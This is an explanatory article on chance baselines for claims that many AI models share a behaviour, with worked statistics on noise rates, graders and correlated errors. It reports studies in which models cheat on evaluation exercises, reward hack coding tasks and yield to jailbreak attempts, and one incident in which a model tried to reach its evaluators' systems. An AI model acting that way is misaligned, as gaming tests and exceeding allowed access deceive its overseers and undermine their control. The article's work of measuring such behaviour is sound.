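# Chance baselines for claims that many AI models share a behaviour

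## What a claim of shared behaviour asserts

Many developers make large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and researchers often run the same tests on a set of them. The set of models in a study is its panel. Studies frequently find that the models in a panel share an error, a weakness, a bias or a habit of breaking rules. How much such a finding means depends on the chance baseline, which is the amount of agreement that would appear even if the models had nothing relevant in common. The baseline is rarely zero, because tests sometimes give wrong results and nearly any model would give the same answer to some questions.

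The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. In July 2026 it reported how often models break the rules of the exercise to find the string. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* summarises the result as "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat". The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives cheating rates for five models from two developers, each run 475 times. The rates range from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4).

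Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran a similar test on 22 models from seven providers. Each model attempted 23 exercises under three prompts: one that didn't mention cheating, one that plainly prohibited it, and one that threatened automatic failure. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated on at least one exercise. DeepSeek-R1-0528 did not cheat under any prompt. A third report, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), covers ten LLMs and nearly 5,000 summaries. Most of the ten stated scientific results more broadly than the original texts did, and the authors conclude that many LLMs have a persistent bias toward doing so.

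A claim of shared behaviour can be about every model tested, 21 of 22 models, most of ten models, or many LLMs. These are claims about different sets of models, and evidence that is ample for one can give almost no support to another.

### The data as a table

Reports that many models share a behaviour rest on a table with one row per model and one column per behaviour. Let X_ij = 1 if the test flags model i as showing behaviour j, and X_ij = 0 otherwise. The test may flag a model that does not show the behaviour. The column sum S_j = X_1j + … + X_nj is the number of models flagged for behaviour j in a panel of n. Most claims of sharing start from a column with a high sum.

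Flags usually come from a measured rate and a cut-off, and the cut-off matters a good deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. A small corner of it looks like this:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
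| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

The misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards. The reward-hacking column gives the share of runs in which the model cheated to complete an ordinary task. With a cut-off of 1%, eight of the nine cells are flagged, and both kinds of misuse appear to be shared by all three models. With a cut-off of 5%, only Gemini 4 Neon has any flagged cells, so no behaviour is shared.

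The number of models that count as cheating in Kouremetis and colleagues' study also depends on the cut-off. Under their sternest prompt, 16 of the 22 models still cheated on at least one exercise. Seven of those cheated on only one, so requiring at least two lowers the count to nine.

The columns can also be items, meaning the individual prompts or questions that every model in the panel receives. An item table holds more detail than a behaviour table because it shows whether two models fail on the same questions, which their overall rates cannot show.

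### Null models, noise rates and p-values

A null model is an explicit description of how the table would arise if the models did not share the claimed behaviour. In the simplest null model, every flag is an error, and errors occur independently in each model. More complex null models allow some questions to be harder than others for the whole panel. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that a claim of too much agreement has no meaning until the analyst has chosen a null model and a population of models and questions. They call both choices subjective, but the analyst should still state them.

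The noise rate is the probability that the test flags a model for a behaviour it does not have. It depends on the whole testing procedure, including the number of runs and the cut-off. AISI used an automated LLM monitor to read the runs. Suppose, for illustration, that this monitor wrongly marked one honest run in 200, and that a single marked run were enough to flag a model. A model that never cheated would then be flagged over 475 runs with probability 1 − 0.995^475, or about 91%. If none of the five models ever cheated, the test would still flag all five with probability 62%.

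AISI's actual result is much stronger than that. The lowest rate in the panel, 7.8%, is about 37 marked runs, whereas the assumed false-alarm rate would produce only two or three. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it misses real cheating. But it did not publish a false-alarm rate, and it treats its figures as lower bounds, which is right only if false alarms are rarer than misses.

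Excess agreement is the observed agreement between models minus the agreement that the chance baseline predicts. For example, suppose two models have noise rates of 10% and 20%, and neither has any of the 200 behaviours on a list. If the errors are independent, the test flags both models for a given behaviour with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or about 4 behaviours in 200. If the analyst finds 11, the excess is 7 behaviours, or 3.5 percentage points. If the analyst also counted behaviours for which neither model is flagged as agreement, the baseline would be 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 74%, so a report that two models "agree on three quarters of the behaviours" could be due entirely to noise.

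The p-value is the probability, computed under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here the probability of 11 or more joint flags is about 0.0025, or one in 400. This is not the probability that the null model is true. A small p-value also does not identify which part of the null model failed. The two models may share some behaviours, but noise rates of 20% and 28% would also predict about 11 joint flags, and a few badly designed tests that flag both models could have the same effect.

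### Five claims that reports run together

A sentence such as "models cheat" can make any of five claims. Each claim has a different null hypothesis, and the decisive evidence for each is in a different part of the table.

| Claim | Hypothesis to reject | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model has the behaviour | No model in the panel has it (the global null) | The strongest row, judged against noise in the whole panel |
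| At least u of the n tested models have it | Fewer than u have it (the partial conjunction null) | The rows left after setting aside the u − 1 strongest |
| All n tested models have it | At least one lacks it | The weakest row |
| Most models in some wider population have it | Half of that population or fewer have it | The number of models and the way researchers chose them |
| Models agree more than independent models would | Agreement is no higher than each model's own rates predict | The joint pattern across items |

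An existence claim can sometimes do without statistics. AISI staff accidentally misconfigured one exercise so that it had no solution. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. One such confirmed incident establishes that at least one model did this at least once. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist for authors that treats only this narrow statement as an existence proof. Expecting the behaviour to recur, or attributing a trait to the model, counts as generalizing. If the evidence is a flag that nobody has checked, the number of models tested also matters, because each added model makes it more likely that at least one striking result will appear through noise.

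A high average does not show how many models share a behaviour. At baseline, the models tested by Kouremetis and colleagues cheated on 33.0% of exercises on average. A third of the panel could have produced that figure by cheating on every exercise while the rest never cheated. The results for individual models rule this out, because 21 models have at least three flagged exercises out of 23. The lowest of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has exactly three. If the detection procedure wrongly flagged 2% of exercises, a model that never cheated would get three or more flags about 1% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 5%, this would happen about 10% of the time. Human reviewers resolved the disputed verdicts, which makes the 2% rate more plausible. Still, "at least 18 models" is a safer claim than "at least 21", since 18 models have five or more flagged exercises.

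A claim that all tested models share a behaviour holds only if it holds for the model that showed the behaviour least. AISI's claim meets that standard, given a tolerable false-alarm rate. The title claim of *Every Model Cheats* does not, because DeepSeek-R1-0528 was never flagged. The data do show that each of the seven providers had at least one model that cheated, but the paper's discussion calls cheating "universal". Having no flags is also weak evidence that a model never cheats. Zero flags in 69 attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 4%, assuming independent attempts and a detector that misses nothing.

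Claims about a wider population need an account of how the panel relates to it. Suppose someone draws five models at random from all frontier models and tests them without error. If all five show the behaviour, the result excludes, at 95% confidence, only population shares below 55%. Four out of four excludes only shares below 47%, which would not support the word "most". The sample size is five models, however many times each is run. AISI's 2,375 runs give precise estimates of the tested models' rates but almost no information about untested models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about psychology experiments on LLMs. Repeated answers from one model share parameters and a training history, so treating them as separate participants inflates the effective sample size.

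Nobody draws such panels at random. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks what a representative sample of LLMs would be and finds no clear principles for choosing one. A partial remedy is to treat model identity as a random effect, which means analysing the data as though the tested models were drawn from a larger population. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this as a check on an experiment with six LLMs. The effects on its measure of hallucination were statistically significant, but six models gave only a very imprecise estimate of how much models differ from one another. The technique accounts for the small number of models but cannot correct for bias in which models were chosen.

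A claim of excess agreement differs from the others because it concerns which items draw the behaviour more than how many models have it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) makes such a claim about one-word answers from 105 models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes one about the wrong answers of more than 350. Models can share a behaviour without any excess agreement. If two models each cheat on a third of the exercises, independently of each other, both will cheat on a ninth of them, and their excess agreement is zero. Excess agreement can also appear in a panel where no model cheats, if a monitor misreads certain exercises and flags the same ones for every model.

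### How a pattern can look shared without being so

Noisy flags are the most obvious cause. With enough models and a lenient cut-off, errors alone will flag several models for the same behaviour. The errors may also be correlated, because one detector usually checks every model. Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the transcripts of all 22 models, including its own, and added pattern-matching and human review because it overlooked evidence in long transcripts. Any blind spot or false alarm that survives such checks can recur across models.

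A prompt can lead every model to behave the same way. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, contains a few ambiguous problems, where the automatic tests accept only one output although the problem statement does not determine it. In some of these, the expected output is arbitrary, and a model can hardly pass without hardcoding the answers or tampering with the tests. Models reward hacked much more often on the ambiguous problems. Models that all fail on such problems may have little in common except that they were given the same problems.

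Models from one developer may also share a base model or training data, so a quirk that arose once can appear in several models. AISI's five models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and six of the 22 in *Every Model Cheats* come from Anthropic. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the panel does, and it can be well below the number of models in the panel.

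A researcher who picks out a striking result after the tests are over can mistake chance for an effect. Among the many comparisons that Kouremetis and colleagues could make between prompts, the largest increase in cheating under the plain prohibition was for Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated on 7 exercises without a prohibition and on 16 with it. They report that this increase is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the prohibition backfired. The same problem arises when a researcher scans many behaviours and writes up the one that the most models show.

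### Twelve models and 200 behaviours

An invented example can put numbers on these effects. A laboratory tests 12 models for 200 candidate behaviours, which makes a table of 2,400 cells. The models belong to four families of three, where a family means models linked by a common developer, base model or training lineage. Their noise rates differ:

| Family | Noise rates of its three models |
|---|---|
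| A | 5%, 5%, 10% |
| B | 5%, 5%, 10% |
| C | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| D | 5%, 10%, 20% |

Six models therefore have a noise rate of 5%, four of 10% and two of 20%. If a model has none of the 200 behaviours, the test will still flag it for an average of 10 at the lowest rate and 40 at the highest. The analyst calls a behaviour shared when the test flags at least u of the 12 models for it. If no model has any of the behaviours and the test's errors are independent, how many behaviours would the analyst still call shared?

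## Chance agreement when each model has its own noise rate

If the analyst in this example calls a behaviour shared whenever the test flags at least four of the 12 models, about 3.4 of the 200 behaviours will count as shared on average, even though no model has any of them. Requiring five models lowers the average to about 0.5, and requiring six lowers it to about 0.05. These figures come from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of flags when errors are independent and each model has its own noise rate.

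### The Poisson-binomial distribution

Let p_i be the noise rate of model i, and let S be the number of models that the test flags for a behaviour that none of them has. The probability of no flags is the product of the terms 1 − p_i. For the 12 models this is 0.95^6 × 0.90^4 × 0.80^2 = 0.309. To find the probability of exactly k flags, take every possible set A of k models, compute the probability that the test flags those models and no others, and add up the results:

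P(S = k) = Σ_A [ Π_(i in A) p_i × Π_(i not in A) (1 − p_i) ]

Twelve models contain 495 different sets of four, so it is easier to add the models one at a time. If f_m(k) is the probability of exactly k flags among the first m models, then

f_m(k) = (1 − p_m) × f_(m−1)(k) + p_m × f_(m−1)(k − 1)

The first m models have exactly k flags if the first m − 1 have k flags and the test doesn't flag model m, or if they have k − 1 flags and it does. For example, two models with noise rates of 5% and 20% produce zero, one or two flags with probabilities 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01. If a third model with a rate of 10% is added, the probability of exactly two flags is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.23 = 0.032.

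The second column below continues the calculation to 12 models. The last column uses the average noise rate of 9.2% for every model instead of each model's own rate.

| Models flagged | Probability | Expected number among 200 behaviours | Probability if every model had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 61.7 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.389 | 77.8 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 43.1 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 13.9 | 0.071 |
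| 4 | 0.0147 | 2.9 | 0.0162 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.4 | 0.0026 |
| 6 or more | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

The probability of four or more flags is 0.017, and the probability of five or more is 0.0024. Five flags would be strong evidence against the null model if the analyst had picked the behaviour in advance, but they are weaker evidence when the analyst has looked through 200 behaviours to find them.

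Using the average rate slightly overstates the chance of a high count, giving 0.0030 for five or more flags. The expected number of flags is 1.1 either way, but the variance of S, which is the sum of the terms p_i(1 − p_i), is largest when all the rates are equal. For example, if two models have noise rates of 0% and 20%, the test never flags both, but if both have a rate of 10%, it flags both one time in a hundred. Using the average rate is cautious for any threshold at least one flag above the expected number, because it overstates the chance of reaching that threshold.

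An error in the overall noise level changes the result much more, so a baseline computed from guessed noise rates is itself more or less a guess. If every model's true noise rate were double the assumed one, the probability of five or more flags would be 0.045 instead of 0.0024, and the analyst should expect nine such behaviours instead of 0.5.

### How single mistakes become flags

A model's noise rate can be far higher than the grader's error rate on a single reply. Suppose a grader, either a person or another LLM, reads 50 replies from each model and wrongly marks 2% of clean replies. If one marked reply is enough for a flag, the test flags a model that never shows the behaviour with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. In a panel of 12 such models, it would flag between seven and eight on average, and a majority about three times in four. Collecting more replies makes this worse, and with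 400 per model, practically every clean model gets a flag.

A stricter rule that requires three marked replies out of 50 reduces the noise rate from 64% to 8%, but makes it very sensitive to the grader's error rate. If the grader wrongly marks 3% of one model's replies instead of 2%, perhaps because that model's writing style confuses it, the noise rate for that model rises to 19%. This is one way models in the same study can have noise rates as different as 5% and 20%. The stricter rule also misses more true cases. A model that shows the behaviour in 4% of its replies would be flagged only about 57% of the time, counting the grader's false marks.

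Even with a perfect grader, sampling variation can put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose a model counts as having the behaviour if it shows it in more than 5% of replies. A model with a true rate of 3% shouldn't count, but in a sample of 50 replies it has a 19% chance of showing the behaviour three or more times, which puts it over 5%. With 400 replies, the chance of exceeding 5% falls to about 1%. Collecting more replies therefore reduces the noise under a cut-off like this one, but increases it if a single appearance of the behaviour is enough for a model to count.

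### Rare behaviour and the rule "seen at least once"

Even when the behaviour is real, the rule "seen at least once" can conceal large differences in how often models show it. Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models, with each model's cheating rate averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, at the high end. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, range from 16.6% to 44.1%.

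A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 96% chance (1 − 0.992^400) of cheating at least once in 400 independent runs. Every other model in the benchmark cheats more often, so its chance is higher. A researcher who gave each model 400 runs and counted any model that ever cheated would probably report that all 20 models cheat. That would be true, but it would group GPT-6.2 Astra with a model that cheats 78 times as often. With a cut-off of 50% of runs, only two of the 20 would count.

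| Model and grader | Flagged after 50 runs | Flagged after 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats in 0.8% of runs, perfect grader | 33% | 96% |
| Cheats in 4.1% of runs, perfect grader | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Never cheats, grader wrongly marks 0.5% of runs | 22% | 87% |
| Never cheats, grader wrongly marks 2% of runs | 64% | over 99.9% |

These probabilities assume that one marked run is enough to flag a model. After 50 runs, an honest model with a mediocre grader is about twice as likely to be flagged as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and has a perfect grader.

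The low scores in the tracker are also the most exposed to noise. If the grader wrongly marked 0.8% of runs as cheating, a model that never cheated could get GPT-6.2 Astra's score, but no plausible grader error could account for a score of 62.8%. Faisal reports five repeats for each variant of a scenario. If a scenario had only one variant, a single cheating run would add 0.2/25, or 0.8 percentage points, to the average, which equals GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Scores such as 1.1% are not multiples of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have a different number of runs. Even so, a score as low as 0.8% probably comes from a handful of runs marked as cheating.

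Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. A 5% cut-off would not flag the model, but its true rate could easily be above 5%. Faisal also describes the scores as shares of scenarios, whereas Gray Swan counts runs, and the two can differ a lot. A model that cheated in 4.1% of runs, at the same rate in every scenario, would cheat at least once in 19% of scenarios with five runs each.

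With enough attempts, "every model" can fail even if each one rarely does. In an earlier contest, in spring 2025, the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous LLMs to carry out 44 kinds of harmful action, and about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The Decoder reported that every system failed to uphold its own security guidelines. Each model faced more than 80,000 attempts on average, so even one that gave way once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly do so at least once. One success may be what matters to a company worried about determined attackers, but the success rate per attempt is much more useful for describing what the models have in common. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, that rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

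### Measuring the noise rate

An analyst can estimate a noise rate by including control prompts, which are designed so that the behaviour cannot occur. In a test for cheating, a control could be an exercise with no shortcut. Any flag on a control is false. The controls should have the same number of replies, the same grader and the same flagging rule as the other prompts, because the analyst needs the error rate of the flag, not only that of the grader.

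Estimating a small noise rate precisely takes many controls. If 100 full control tests of a model produce five false flags, the estimated noise rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. That interval includes 10%, double the estimate, and doubling every rate in the 12-model example increased the expected number of false findings almost twentyfold. A cautious analyst can compute the baseline with both the estimates and the upper limits. Controls also need to resemble the real prompts, because a grader that is accurate on simple controls may still make mistakes on long or ambiguous transcripts.

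The other common method is to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions. Suppose the grader marks 100 of 5,000 replies. Reviewers check 50 of the marked replies and find 20 mistakes, so about 40 of the 100 marks are probably false. They also check 200 unmarked replies and find one that the grader missed, which suggests about 25 misses among all the unmarked replies. That leaves roughly 4,915 clean replies, of which the grader wrongly marked 40, or 0.8%. The flagging formula uses this rate, not the 40% of marks that are wrong, which depends on how common the behaviour is.

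Studies of cheating have used several versions of these checks. UK AISI used cheating examples found by hand to estimate how often its monitor missed cheating. Estimating how often it raised false alarms would take a set of runs known to be honest. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This removes most false positives, so their rate doesn't need to be estimated, but it doesn't reveal cheating that the search tool missed. NIST's benchmarks also had more samples for some models than others, and a model with more samples has more chances to show a rare behaviour.

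*EvilGenie* compared an LLM judge, held-out tests and a detector for edited test files with human review and with one another. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little to it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) largely avoids the need for a judge by planting shortcuts in computer-terminal tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. However, any such check covers only the shortcuts that the researchers planted.

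An error rate from one study may be badly wrong for another. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when the prompt didn't mention it. They contrast this with the rates from two earlier audits, 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits differ in models and methods, and a share of all logs is not comparable with a share of successes, so the gap does not show how much cheating the earlier audits missed. But because of the gap, it is unsafe to assume that a detector will behave the same way on new models and transcripts.

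### One grader for the whole panel

The Poisson-binomial calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent between models. This is doubtful when the same grader reads every model's replies.

In the 12-model example, suppose the grader misunderstands 10 of the 200 behaviours and flags each clean model on those 10 with probability 50%. Its error rates on the other 190 are slightly lower than before, which keeps each model's overall noise rate at 5%, 10% or 20%. The expected number of behaviours with five or more flags then rises from 0.5 to about eight, and nearly all of them are among the 10 misunderstood behaviours.

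An analyst who estimated only one noise rate per model would see nothing wrong, because those rates haven't changed. The controls need to cover individual behaviours, or at least types of behaviour, so that the analyst can see whether false flags are concentrated in the same columns of the table. A second grader of a different kind also helps if it doesn't make the same mistakes. If resources are limited, human checks are most valuable on the behaviours with the most flags, since the analyst is about to report those as shared. The reviewers should also see some replies that the grader didn't flag, without being told which ones it flagged.

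### Observed and expected joint failure

The same calculation can use each model's total failure rate in place of its noise rate. The baseline can then be used to check whether the models fail on the same items more often than independent models with those failure rates would. This use takes the failures as real, whereas the noise-rate baseline is used to check whether they are errors of the test.

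Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, applied this idea to people who face several automated decisions. A job applicant whom every employer's software wrongly rejects is much worse off than one whom only some reject. Their measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the expected rate:

H = (share of people whom all k models fail) / (FAIL_1 × FAIL_2 × … × FAIL_k)

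FAIL_i is the failure rate of model i. The denominator is the last term of the Poisson-binomial distribution, the probability that all k models fail. H is 1 when joint failures are as common as independence predicts, and more than 1 when the models fail the same people more often than that.

They used H to test whether models that share components fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they trained models on census and credit data, each to predict something different about the same person, such as employment or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same n people or each on its own sample of n people from the same dataset. Sharing the training data generally raised H but barely changed the models' error rates, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the difference. There were exceptions, which they attribute partly to the small and unstable number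 of joint failures.

Sharing a pretrained model did not consistently raise H. For predictions about photographs of celebrities, models that the team trained from scratch had a higher H than models built on CLIP, a pretrained image model. The team had expected the opposite. In the language experiments, all the models came from one pretrained model, RoBERTa, and H was highest when the team left its parameters unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. A high H is therefore evidence that failures coincide, but it does not reliably measure how much the models have in common.

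Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the method to commercial products. They used an existing audit of systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The audit covers 11 datasets in speech recognition, facial emotion recognition and sentiment analysis, and three systems attempted every item in each dataset. They compared the observed numbers of failures per item with the full Poisson-binomial distribution.

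On DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three systems have error rates of 0.217, 0.259 and 0.472. If they failed independently, all three would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7% of the recordings, or about 53. They all failed on 12.9%, or about 258. The gap is about 28 standard deviations, too large for sampling variation to explain. When the most accurate system failed, both of the others also failed 59% of the time, against the 12% that independence predicts. In all 11 datasets, the three systems were all wrong, and also all right, more often than independence predicts.

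The apparent size of the excess depends on whether one subtracts the baseline or divides by it. The expected rates below are products of the error rates that Toups and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Expected joint failure | Observed joint failure | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (facial emotion) | 3.8% | 15.2% | 11.4 points | 4.0 |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 2.7% | 12.9% | 10.2 points | 4.9 |
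| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 0.3% | 6.5% | 6.2 points | 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 0.004% | 1.0% | 1.0 point | about 260 |

The difference ranks the four datasets in exactly the opposite order to the ratio. Toups and colleagues found the same reversal within a single dataset of faces. The difference between observed and expected joint failure was larger for faces whose emotion human annotators disagreed about, whereas the ratio was largest for faces they mostly agreed on. The difference better reflects the number of people affected. The ratio is better for detecting coincidences among accurate systems, but it becomes unstable when the expected rate is tiny. It is best to publish both, along with the observed and expected rates.

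Joint failures can also persist as a system improves. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment system reduced its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 correct items. Before the update, 36.7% of its mistakes were on items that all three systems got wrong. The update corrected 78 of these joint failures but introduced new mistakes on 78 items that the other two systems already got wrong, so the number of joint failures didn't change.

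People also show this kind of excess agreement. The same study compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The models' errors coincided more often than would be expected if they were independent, and the dermatologists' errors coincided even more. The independence baseline is therefore easy to exceed, and exceeding it does not show that models share code or training data.

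Toups and colleagues chose not to correct their main baseline for item difficulty. They argue that difficulty depends on the observer, because an item that is hard for one class of models may be easy for another, or for people. A correction would tie the measure to whichever group the item was hard for. They also easily labelled a sample of faces that all three systems had misclassified. The choice suits their purpose, since a person whom every system fails is equally badly off whatever the reason. It is less suitable for a claim that models share a quirk, because a recording too noisy for any system to process adds to the excess just as much as a flaw the three systems share.

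## Prompts that push every model the same way

Some questions are hard for almost any model, so two models can fail together far more often than their overall error rates suggest without having anything else relevant in common. Suppose two models each fail on 90% of the questions in the hard half of a test and 10% of those in the easy half. If their errors on any given question are independent, both will fail on 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of the questions. Multiplying their overall failure rates, which are 50% each, gives only 25%. When one model fails on a question, the question is probably hard, so the other model is more likely to fail on it too.

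Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their main baseline, but explored a correction for it in an appendix. They assume that a fraction α of the items is hard for every model and the rest are easy. If a model's overall error rate is FAIL_i, then

error rate on hard items = (1 + Δ) × FAIL_i

error rate on easy items = (1 − αΔ/(1 − α)) × FAIL_i

This keeps each model's overall error rate unchanged. Models fail independently within each group of items, so the new baseline is a weighted average of two Poisson-binomial distributions.

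If the three systems failed independently on the spoken digits of DIGIT, all three would be expected to fail on 2.7% of the recordings. Suppose that 30% of the recordings double every system's error rate (α = 0.3, Δ = 1). On those recordings the error rates rise from 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% to 43.4%, 51.8% and 94.4%, so all three systems fail on 21.2% of them. On the other 70%, the rates fall to 12.4%, 14.8% and 27.0%, and all three fail on only 0.5%. The expected joint failure rate is then 0.3 × 21.2% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 6.7%. The observed rate was 12.9%, so the excess over the expected rate falls from 10.2 percentage points to 6.2.

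A more extreme split between easy and hard recordings would explain more of the excess, up to the point where the weakest system fails on every hard recording and no easy one. Hard recordings would then make up 47.2% of the dataset, and the expected joint failure rate would be 0.217 × 0.259 / 0.472 = 11.9%, which is within sampling error of the observed 12.9%. The correction can therefore explain nearly all of the excess, but only by defining a hard recording as one that the weakest system gets wrong, without using any property of the recording itself.

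Toups and colleagues fitted α and Δ to each of their 11 datasets. In most of them, the best fit came from treating 20% or 30% of the items as hard, with Δ between about 1 and 4, so the error rate on hard items was up to five times the average. They point out that agreement between models about which items are hard is itself a form of homogeneity. This agreement could come from the items or from the way companies build the models, so a good fit does not rule out a shared flaw.

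An outside measure of difficulty avoids this circularity. In the study of skin lesions, two dermatologists both classified 356 of the photographs correctly, and on those the two models' joint outcomes matched what independence predicts. On the 155 photographs that both dermatologists got wrong, the models failed together and succeeded together more often than independence predicts. Difficulty for people therefore predicts where the models' outcomes coincide, though it doesn't obviously explain the joint successes. Toups and colleagues speculate that these photographs contain few useful cues, so the models rely on the same few features. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two dermatologists and two models. On the faces, the models' outcomes coincided more than independence predicts at every level of disagreement between human annotators, so ambiguity is not the whole explanation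 there either.

### Differences between items and differences between models

Differences between items widen the null distribution, which makes high counts more likely by chance. Differences between models narrow it. Let p_ij be the probability that the test flags model i on item j. If the flags on each item are independent, the variance of S, the number of models flagged, has two parts:

Var(S) = average over items of Σ_i p_ij(1 − p_ij) + variance over items of Σ_i p_ij

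The second part is zero if every item is equally likely to produce flags. The 12-model example shows how large the two effects are. The last row of the table assumes that every model's noise rate doubles on 30% of the 200 behaviours and is lower on the rest, so that the averages stay the same.

| Null model | Variance of S | Expected behaviours with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Every model has the average noise rate | 1.00 | 0.6 |
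| Each model has its own noise rate | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Each model has its own rate, and 30% of behaviours double it | 1.43 | 2.7 |

An analyst who ignores the differences between behaviours will expect only about a fifth of the false findings that would occur. Ignoring the differences between models has little effect on the expected number.

### Shared wrong answers

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can partly control for difficulty by counting only the questions that both models get wrong and checking whether they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues measured agreement this way. Their baseline assumes that a model that gets a question wrong picks uniformly among the wrong options. With K options, two such models choose the same one with probability 1/(K − 1), and the baseline for a whole test averages this probability over its questions.

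Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards. HELM, run at Stanford, has 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, so the baseline is one third. Mean agreement across pairs of models was 60%. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the baseline is 12.7% and mean agreement was 42.3%. Agreement exceeded the baseline for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

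Models rarely choose all the wrong options equally often. If a fraction π_k of wrong answers goes to option k, two independent models that both err will choose the same option with probability Σ_k π_k². This probability is 1/(K − 1) when all the wrong options are equally popular and higher otherwise. Suppose that on every HELM question one wrong option attracted 75% of the errors and the other two shared the rest equally. Two independent models that both erred would then agree 59% of the time, almost the observed average. The gap between 33% and 60% therefore shows that models' errors are not spread evenly, but it could exist without any link between particular models.

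The agreement between some pairs of models is much harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Tempting options can't account for this, because options that tempting would have made other pairs of models agree nearly as often. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

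A model can also favour one option whatever the question. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) measures how often a model makes the same choice when the options appear in a different order. A model that picks one option 93% of the time will be consistent in 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of cases even if the question has no effect on its choices. The study therefore subtracts the consistency that each model's preference would produce. Two models that share a preference this strong would likewise agree on 87% of the items even if the question had no effect on their choices.

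Position can have a similar effect in longer texts. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), each model picks a fifth of the sentences in a document. Two of the models overlapped on 62.3% of their picks. Models that picked sentences uniformly at random would overlap on about 20%, but the models' tendency to pick from certain places in the text would by itself produce an overlap of 42.0%. Measured against this second baseline, the excess is about 20 percentage points, compared with 42 for the uniform baseline.

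The same study shows that a null model can contain errors. The study's baseline has to give each simulated model as many sentences as the real one picked, and two earlier versions did not. Before the correction, two pairs of classical algorithms appeared to agree more than the study's human benchmark. Afterward, all ten classical pairs had excess agreement within 0.011 of zero, and every pair that included a random selector was within 0.006. Running selectors that have nothing in common through the whole analysis is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

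### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and subtract the amount that the models' accuracies predict. If two models give the correct option average probabilities of p_1 and p_2, their baseline is

c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) × average of 1/(K − 1)

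Observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each answers at random according to its own stated probabilities. The measure, called CAPA, is the excess divided by the largest excess possible:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

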